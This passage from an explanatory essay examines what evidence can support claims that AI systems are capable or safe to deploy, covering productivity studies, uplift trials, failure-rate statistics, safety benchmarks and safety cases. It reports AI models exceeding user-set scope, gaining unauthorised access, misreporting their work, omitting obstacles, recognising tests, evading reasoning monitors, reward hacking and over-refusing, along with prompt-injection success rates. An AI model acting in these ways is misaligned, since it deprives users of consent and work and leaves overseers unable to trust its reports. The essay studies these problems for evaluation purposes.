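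Comparing users with non-users would have been badly misleading, because early adopters were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than other developers before they adopted AI. Instead, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used 113 people who never adopted AI to estimate what would have changed anyway. If an adopter goes from 10 pull requests a month to 13, while the others go from 10 to 11 over the same months, the estimated effect is an 18% increase (1.3/1.1) instead of 30%.

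By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI. It kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level under strict controls for month-to-month changes. The company as a whole came close to its target after ten months.

The method assumes that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as people who never adopted it. A developer who starts using AI when joining a busy new project breaks that assumption. The growth with use is harder to interpret than the initial 12%, because a developer with a lot to finish in March will both use AI more and submit more code. He and colleagues think there is strong evidence that AI raised output, but they don't claim to know the exact size of the effect.

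The company had also made the number of merged pull requests its official target, which gave people a reason to produce more of them. The researchers checked for this and found that the added pull requests were larger, not smaller, and that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. However, the load on each reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Rates of reverted code stayed flat. A claim that AI doubled the company's productivity would leave out the extra reviewing.

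Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further down the line. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with records of their AI use. Coding activity rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% once interactive agents were added and by 180% with autonomous agents as well. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The number of new apps in four app stores also grew, but downloads and reviews did not grow with it. (The researchers calculated no effect on releases for the autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, so the 180% and the 30% don't cover quite the same tools.)

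Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to work that people still do, such as testing and reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard production function with that elasticity and equal weights, multiplying the AI's part by 2.8 while people do as much as before gives

(0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.24

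or 24% more output. Even unlimited AI effort would add only 26%. The equal weights are our assumption, but the calculation shows how a 180% rise in coding could produce a rise in releases of roughly the size observed.

The developers chose their own tools here too, so the exact percentages are less reliable than if the tools had been assigned at random. The steep decline from code to releases is more reliable, because a bias towards productive developers would tend to inflate the figures at every stage. The law firm would make the equivalent mistake if it counted A's drafts when it wanted to know how many leases clients sign.

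### Who took part, and when

The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% of them undergraduates, received materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and worked on separate tasks instead of a complete project. The results don't show what the same models would do for a trained biologist, or for a novice who first has to set up a laboratory. The average can also miss effects that matter for safety. If a model made a great difference to one person in fifty and none to the rest, a group of 77 would contain one or two such people.

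Practice may matter as much as background. The novices had four hours of training in using language models. Those who used the models more did no better in cell culture, but this doesn't show that practice wouldn't help, because the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned and people who were stuck may have asked more questions. METR found no clear learning effect over a developer's first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, while He and colleagues found gains that grew for months. Both could be right if learning is slow, or if part of the later gain comes from busy developers using AI more.

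Results of this kind go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the novices were still in the laboratory, and the results came out six months after the last session. If an old model helped people, its stronger successors usually will too, provided they answer the same requests, but a finding that it helped little gives much less reassurance about a new model.

### Experts who imagine the control group

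Developers need evidence about a new model within weeks, so some system cards report short exercises with experts instead of full trials. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, as thezvi quotes it, describes two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second said they could not possibly have completed the task within its 16 hours without the model.

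Those statements describe what people believe about an attempt they never made. The experienced developers in METR's study made the same kind of judgement about their own daily work and were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. Over the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, the people with language models came to think them less useful, while the people without them grew more convinced that the models would have helped.

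Outside graders also estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. This comparison is also imagined, and it measures only the work needed to recreate one particular report. Someone without the model might have reached an equally useful result with less work. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so even participants who finished in time were far from having a workable plan.

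The exercises are still useful for finding out how a model fails, which a score could easily hide. According to the card, Mythos 5.2 cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Anthropic also ran a more formal virology trial, reported in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that card, participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and none produced a complete protocol. Counting errors in a written plan is better than asking people how much help they had, but it doesn't test whether they could carry out the plan.

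A control group would be feasible even in a small exercise, because the effect the experts describe is very large. If the bacteriophage participants were right, only about three in sixteen could have finished without Mythos 5.2. Suppose Anthropic had given the model to eight of them at random, and all eight had finished but only two of the other eight had. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

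## Why can an accuracy figure not show that a system is safe to deploy?

People often defend claim 7, that a system is safe to deploy in a stated setting, by arguing that it scored highly on a test, so it will rarely fail in use and will therefore do little harm. Suppose the supplier of the tenants' advice line puts 500 questions to the whole system, including the search tool and the filter, and a housing lawyer finds nothing harmful in any of the answers. That is much better evidence than model A's 81% on the law exam, because it comes from the system that tenants will use. It still doesn't show that the line is safe, because both steps of the argument need assumptions that 500 answers can't support.

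### What a clean test leaves open

If the line gives a harmful answer with probability p, independently each time, the chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the chance that 500 answers are all harmless is about 61%, so a line that gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand would probably pass the supplier's test without a failure.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test, we look for the p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

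(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 500 clean trials, it gives a limit of 0.6%. (Wilson's method gives 0.8%, mainly because its interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side.)

If tenants ask the advice line 1,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.6% means six harmful answers a day. At the same rate, a general chatbot with ten million uses a day would give 60,000 harmful answers.

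| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But the supplier can't claim a rate below one in a million without about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

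Reliability engineers have long known about this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discussed aircraft software meant to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. They also found that if we know almost nothing about a program beforehand, a period without failures gives it only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about twelve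 and a half years.

The trials also have to be independent. The safety company Gray Swan tracks how often AI agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Even if Astra had never cheated in those scenarios, it might still cheat in about 11% of similar ones, because we learn little about other scenarios by repeating the same 25.

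A test of ordinary size can easily miss rare but serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The company found three of them after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access. If each of the three took up one transcript, a random sample of 500 would have had about a 1% chance of including any of them.

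The first scan also missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts passed a first check for signs of internet access, so the overall rate of four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million, includes many trials in which the system may have had no chance to fail. We can learn little from a failure rate without knowing how many trials gave the system that chance.

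### The same accuracy, different harm

The second step of the argument goes from rare failures to little harm. An accuracy score counts every wrong answer equally, so it leaves out how bad each one is. Expected harm includes it:

expected harm = N × Σ pₖ × sₖ

Here N is the number of uses, pₖ is the share of uses that end in a failure of kind k, and sₖ is the average harm from one such failure. The sum runs over all kinds of failure.

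Suppose the supplier has two versions of the advice line, Oak and Elm. Each answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly, so both are 95% accurate. The amounts below are invented.

| Kind of failure | Harm per failure | Oak's failures | Elm's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives old office hours | £5 | 480 | 300 |
| Recommends the wrong form | £50 | 20 | 150 |
| Says a tenant can ignore a court date | £10,000 | 0 | 50 |
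| Total harm | | £3,400 | £509,000 |

Elm does about 150 times as much harm as Oak, and a tenth of Elm's mistakes cause 98% of its harm. A third version with an accuracy of only 90% would be far safer than Elm if its only mistakes were about the office hours.

Oak's total may be too low. Oak gave no wrong advice about court dates in 10,000 questions, but by the rule of three it might still do so up to three times per 10,000. Three such mistakes would add £30,000 to the total, almost nine times the harm from all the mistakes the supplier observed. A severe enough kind of failure can account for most of the expected harm even if it never occurred in the test.

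Pricing each failure requires judgement, and many people would object to putting any price on a lost home or a death. The sum also doesn't capture how failures combine. If a change in the law makes one of Oak's deadlines wrong, every tenant who asks about it that week will get the same wrong answer, and the local legal aid office may be unable to help them all. A developer who rejects the formula still has to decide which failures matter most, which the accuracy score doesn't show.

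### When use differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of future use, but questions written by the supplier are not a random sample. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings tested.

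Even a small group of unusual users can account for most of a system's failures. Suppose the supplier tests three million single questions without a failure and claims a failure rate below one in a million. In use, 1% of tenants have long conversations with the line, and one in a thousand of those conversations ends in harmful advice. The overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, ten times the claimed limit.

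An average rate is even less informative when people search for failures. A strange input that makes the system fail might almost never turn up in a random sample, but anyone who finds it can use it every day or publish it. Gray Swan's tracker also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Against the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker who made up to 15 attacks on each of 100 agents would have about a 90% chance of compromising at least one. Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure.

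Outside testers seldom have as much time as determined attackers. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

The system can also change after the test. Kaplan notes that providers update models without changing their names, and cites work by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

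Kaplan also describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks during training. After more safety training on chat-style prompts, the model did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. If the supplier trained its model on questions in the same style as the safety test, a result with no failures would be weak evidence that the model behaves safely when it can also send letters.

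### What a system can do and what it tends to do

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6.1 Astra kept to what the user had allowed, which the company calls scope authorisation. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on reporting to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen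 GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

These concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI had also been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing a task, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

An agent can get a higher accuracy score by ignoring its limits. Suppose the advice line can write to landlords, and a test has 100 tasks, 20 of which require the tenant's consent before the agent sends a letter. A careful agent stops to ask on those 20. If the scorer checks only whether the letter was sent, the careful agent gets 80% and an agent that never asks gets 100%. A supplier that chose by score would pick the agent that writes to landlords without the tenants' consent.

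OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) connects the delay to work on stronger safeguards. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. Jain's description of the bar doesn't include a number, so outsiders can't tell how far below it GPT-6.1 Astra was or how far above it GPT-6.2 Astra is.

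### Models that recognise a test

A test of propensity assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use, which may be false if the model can distinguish the two. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the supplier's 500 questions as test items and always behaves well on those. Only the other 50 then provide information about its behaviour in use, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on its failure rate instead of 0.6%. If the model recognises every question, even a million clean trials provide no limit.

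Recent models recognise many tests, and developers report that this is becoming more common. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning, so that reasoning may not always reveal what the model has noticed. Thezvi concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, future versions of Astra will always know when they are in a test. A comparison of two versions can't establish that, but evaluators would be unwise to assume the opposite.

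Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that some of Anthropic's models have changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, and that the company considers its ways of measuring this imperfect.

A model that recognises a test may not act on it, however. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models often behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Kaplan's own questions were easy to recognise as test questions, but there was no sign that the most recognisable ones distorted the results. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations to make it behave in a test as it did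 with real users. That method could help developers, but outsiders generally don't have access to a commercial model's activations.

A model that recognizes a test may also look less safe than it is, because if it believes nothing is real, it might do things that it would avoid with real victims. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. Models may also deliberately underperform on capability tests, and evaluators need other methods to detect this.

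Researchers disagree about how much reassurance behavioural tests still provide. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to serve long-term goals. Both could be right, since evidence about today's models may be good enough to rule out an elaborate plan but not to estimate how often a model will overstep its instructions.

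### Whether a safety benchmark does better

A safety benchmark avoids one of these problems because it measures harmful behaviour directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines such an evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. Anthropic also acknowledges that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that somebody built.

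The most common safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, so a model that refuses everything would get 100%. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company on conversations about suicide: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." The advice line could likewise avoid harmful answers about eviction by refusing to discuss it, but some tenants would then miss their court dates.

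Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. On subjects such as cybersecurity, it wants the model to help with the legitimate part of a request and withhold details that would enable an attack. High refusal rates are a drawback even when caution is reasonable. In an older comparison, OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in some tests of whether models make up facts. Refusing avoided many false statements but made the models less useful, and their accuracy was still low on the questions they did answer.

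A model can also refuse a request at first and help with it later. Business Standard gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question looks harmless on its own, but together they show an intention to exploit someone. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

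Scores from conversations with several replies aren't comparable with scores from single questions. If each reply independently had a 0.5% chance of being inappropriate, about 5% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one inappropriate reply. The real figure could be higher, because a determined user builds on each answer, or lower, if earlier messages make the model more likely to refuse. Measuring it requires testing whole conversations, and the result depends on whether the simulated user is as persistent and inventive as real users.

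*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one general capability score and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores rose closely with capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as safer without having made any separate progress on safety. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they contained more knowledge that could help an attacker.

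Those models are now old, but later evidence is similar for some benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that scores on the bias test BBQ correlated with scores on reasoning tests. Other safety scores are harder to improve through capability alone. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, got worse at staying within scope even though it got better at complex tasks.

A safety score that rises with capability can still be useful. If a stronger model misreads fewer eviction notices, tenants are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The score becomes misleading when a developer credits the gain to safety training or assumes that it extends to harms that capability makes worse. Anthropic's guidance separates tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour, and a developer needs the second kind to credit safety training.

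### Reasons to hold a system back

These objections all concern good results. A bad result can be enough to stop a release. If the advice line had given five harmful answers out of 500, its failure rate would very probably be at least 0.4%, which would mean about 40,000 harmful answers a day at ten million daily uses. If a failure is severe enough, a single clear case might be sufficient. OpenAI decided that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority too often in tests without needing to know exactly how often it would do so in use.

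This is a strong reply, and it justifies running safety tests even when passing them proves little. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about whether its models are safe. But the reply holds only if the failures are real, rather than caused by a faulty scorer or a confusing prompt, and if similar situations will occur in use. Holding a system back can also do harm if the people who would have used it get worse help elsewhere.

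### Forecasting failures that the test did not produce

Developers may not need three million trials if they can extrapolate from fewer. A query that produces a harmless answer once may produce a harmful one if someone repeats it often enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they call the chance that a query produces a harmful answer its elicitation probability. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many answers to the query, or sometimes by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

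The worst queries in a larger sample usually have higher elicitation probabilities. To forecast how much higher, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of queries.

Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend is a straight line on this scale, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of a thousand queries with one answer each would probably not have elicited the behavior even once.

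The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

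The forecasts also assume that the test queries and the queries sent after deployment come from the same source. Unlike real attackers, the ones Jones and colleagues simulated don't adapt to the model's answers. The method needs a clear definition of the harmful behaviour, so it can't forecast a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Because each forecast depends on only ten queries, another test set could give a noticeably different line.

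OpenAI addressed the first assumption more directly for GPT-6 Astra by simulating deployment on internal Codex traffic and using the results to forecast misaligned behaviour. Using this traffic makes the test more like use within the company, but the general public may use the model differently.

### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

A developer may be able to run millions of trials, but people can't read millions of answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how an AI grader can help to certify that a system's failure rate is below a chosen tolerance, α. The starting assumption is that the system fails too often, and it is certified only if the data show otherwise. The method is designed so that a system whose true failure rate is at or above α has at most, say, a 5% chance of being certified.

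As when correcting a single score, people first check the grader on a small sample of answers, and it then labels a large one. If the system's true failure rate were exactly α, the grader would flag this share of its answers:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

TPR is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags. The system passes only if its flagged share is below α′ by a margin that covers the chance error in both samples.

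Suppose the supplier wants to certify a failure rate below 5%, and its grader flags 95% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. Then α′, the share of answers the grader would flag at a 5% failure rate, is 14.25%. If people have checked the grader on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and it then labels 10,000 new ones, the margin is 4.7 points, so the system passes only if the grader flags less than 9.5% of its answers. Even a flawless system would normally fail, because the grader would flag about 10% of its answers by mistake. Checking 1,000 harmless answers instead of 100 would reduce the margin to 1.6 points, and a system with a true failure rate of 3% would then have about an even chance of passing.

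Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a tolerance of 25%, far higher than anyone would accept for serious harm. They also find that every practical method loses power compared with an ideal one that uses the grader's exact error rates. At a tolerance of one in a million, this loss makes the method useless with the supplier's grader. By the same formula, people would have to check about 340 billion harmless answers to give a flawless system a 50% chance of passing.

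*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes better use of a small number of human labels by limiting the grader's error rates to a plausible range. This makes the estimated failure rate less variable but adds a small bias. The bias may not matter at a tolerance of 5%, but even a tiny one could be larger than a tolerance of one in a million.

For very rare failures, the supplier would do better to use the grader as a filter and have people check everything it flags. False alarms would then take up the checkers' time but wouldn't count as failures. If the grader catches a share c of the harmful answers and the checkers confirm none in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 3/(c × n). With c at 50%, the supplier needs six million trials without a confirmed failure, instead of three million, to claim a rate below one in a million.

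Either way, the grader's error rates have to hold for new answers. This is hardest to confirm for the most serious failures because there are few examples of them to check. Feng and colleagues also assume that both samples are drawn independently from the same source, so their certificate doesn't cover tenants whose questions differ from those in the samples.

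## What evidence can support a decision to deploy?

A test score can't show that the tenants' advice line is safe, but the supplier can argue for claim 7 by combining several kinds of evidence. Engineers call this a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, and some AI companies now publish similar documents.

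### The parts of a safety case

The supplier first has to name the system, the setting and the tolerable risk. The system is one fixed version of model A with its search tool, instructions and filter, and the setting is written questions from tenants in one city. The supplier and the local legal aid office might agree to tolerate one conversation in 100,000 with advice that could make someone lose their home. They have to agree on this before they see any results, just as a company has to set a non-inferiority margin in advance.

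The supplier then breaks the conclusion into sub-claims, each with its evidence and known weaknesses:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The filter passes eviction cases to a human adviser | No misses on 3,000 past eviction enquiries | Those tenants telephoned, and people may write differently |
| If the filter misses a case, the answer is rarely dangerous | With the filter off, no dangerous answers to 60 eviction questions | Cases that get past the filter may be unusual |
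| Advisers reply before the court date | Response times over the past year | The line may bring in more cases |
| No other kind of answer could cost a tenant their home | Legal aid staff listed possible harms from old complaints | They may have overlooked one |

By the rule of three, the filter misses at most 1 eviction case in 1,000, and at most 1 in 20 answers to eviction questions is dangerous. If a tenth of conversations concern evictions, the rate of dangerous answers is at most

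0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million, half the tolerable rate. (Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being too low, so the confidence in their product is about 90%.) To support the same limit by testing whole conversations, the supplier would need 600,000 of them without a failure. A safety case can therefore support much lower failure rates than direct testing, because it uses knowledge of how the system works.

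The calculation assumes that the last two rows of the table are correct and that the 60 questions resemble the cases the filter misses. If a tenant's wording is so odd that the filter doesn't recognise an eviction, model A may misread it too. If half of A's answers to such questions were dangerous, the rate would be 50 in a million, five times the tolerable rate, even though both studies would still be correct about the questions they used.

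### Two sound studies, one unsound argument

Brett Reynolds states the general principle in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Inferences C₁ and C₂ can each have good evidence even if the chain from C₁ to C₂ does not. Reynolds recommends checking each join by writing down five things about the end of one study and the start of the next: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Wherever the two descriptions differ, the argument needs further evidence to connect them.

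Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts come with the question, and a firm separately finds that its lawyers catch 99% of invented citations in drafts from a product built on a model. These results don't show that the finished memos are nearly always right, because neither study measured how often the product's search misses a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow. If that happens on 20% of requests and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, a fifth of the memos will have a serious defect.

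Companies that sell legal research tools made a similar unsupported inference. They advertised products as giving "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", or as avoiding hallucination, on the grounds that the products drew on trusted legal sources. A reliable database was evidence about only one component of a product, and nobody had published evidence about the answers. Magesh and co-authors (2025), whose results Reynolds cites, tested the tools and found that those from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

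Two studies can also match in all five respects and still not support a chain. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft contains a defect, and Z whether the final memo does after a lawyer's review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states d of the draft. A study of lawyers' reviews usually estimates P(Z | D), which leaves out B. This is only a safe substitute if the benchmark score tells us nothing more about the review once we know whether the draft has a defect.

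For example, suppose a high-scoring system has defects in 10% of its drafts and a low-scoring one in 40%, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects overall. Multiplying each system's defect rate by the 10% that lawyers miss predicts defects in 1% of the high scorer's final memos and 4% of the low scorer's. But the high scorer's defects may mostly be missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the low scorer's may mostly be invented citations, which are easy to check. If lawyers catch 58% of the high scorer's defects and 98% of the low scorer's, the overall catch rate is still 90%, but defects remain in 4.2% of the high scorer's memos and 0.8% of the low scorer's.

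### A law firm's study of its own memos

Reynolds works through a longer case with invented results. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model, and an employment-law group in Ontario is considering a product built on that model. The product searches the firm's legal database and drafts a one-page memo, which a lawyer then reviews line by line. The firm wants to use the product for only two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice a dismissed employee should get.

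The firm freezes every component and develops its prompts and scoring rules on older files. It then tests the product on later files it has set aside, using 200 requests of each kind and only one from any client file. Before the product drafts anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite. The product writes two drafts per request, and the firm adds similar but irrelevant cases to the search results for one of them. Different lawyers review the two drafts. Scorers check the memos before and after the review without knowing which draft is which.

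A memo counts as defective if it cites something that can't be found, if a cited passage doesn't support the point it's cited for, or if a required authority is missing. The firm also decides in advance that it will call a use supported if the one-sided 95% upper limit on the defect rate after review is below 3% and no untraceable citation remains. It will call the use defeated if the rate is clearly above 3% or an untraceable citation remains, and unresolved otherwise.

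| Kind of request | Defects in 200 drafts | Defects after review | 95% limit on the final rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary search | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Defeated |

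In the ordinary condition, review reduced defects by 97% in termination memos but by only 65% in notice memos. If the firm had studied only termination memos and assumed that its lawyers reviewed notice memos equally well, it would have predicted one or two defective notice memos after review instead of 18. Two of those 18 memos also contained untraceable citations, which alone would rule out the use.

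The firm wants to know whether irrelevant search results cause trouble, and the ordinary drafts provide no evidence about that, so it needs more cases with irrelevant results added. Pooling the two termination rows would give 3 defects in 400 and a limit of about 1.9%, which looks like a pass but doesn't answer the firm's question.

The developer's benchmark score plays no part in these results. Reynolds distinguishes three ways in which studies can relate to one another:

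- In composition, the conclusion of one study is a premise of the next. To connect the benchmark to its memos in this way, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests and see whether those with higher scores made fewer errors. With only one system, the score is the same for every memo and can't explain which ones fail.
- In convergence, separate studies support the same claim without feeding into one another. A benchmark, an expert assessment and an experiment on how a model reaches its answers could all support a claim that it reasons well.
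- In replacement, direct evidence makes an earlier inference unnecessary. The firm's study does this, and it would be just as informative if the developer had never published a score.

The firm can therefore approve the product for termination clauses with ordinary search results and full review. It has no evidence about other offices or a later version of the model. It still has to decide whether reviewed drafts are worth the lawyers' time compared with having no assistant, using the product only to suggest searches, or checking its drafts more lightly. The study provides error rates and review times for this decision, but the firm chose the 3% limit itself.

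The full design is expensive. Reynolds accepts that a smaller firm could instead check some closed files, run the product alongside ordinary work without using its memos, and record incidents. This evidence would support a narrower approval that lists rare failures and untested conditions as unresolved.

### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains an argument of this kind. A Risk Report, unlike a system card, covers the company's models together and presents an argument about the risk of catastrophe from them. The series grew out of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". ai.rud.is' commentary on the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company has now raised its rating for misalignment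 in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It can be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour generally, or context-dependent, appearing only in some situations. The argument has eight main claims, summarised here:

| Number | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong hidden capabilities | Unlikely |
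| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
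| 7 | The analysis of possible threats is sufficient | Yes |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Claims 3 and 6 work like the sub-claims about the advice line's filter and answers. If, for illustration, we take "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. This calculation requires the 60% to apply to models whose misalignment escaped every assessment, and such models might also be unusually good at getting around safeguards. Anthropic is less confident about claim 6 than about claim 5, which is consistent with that concern.

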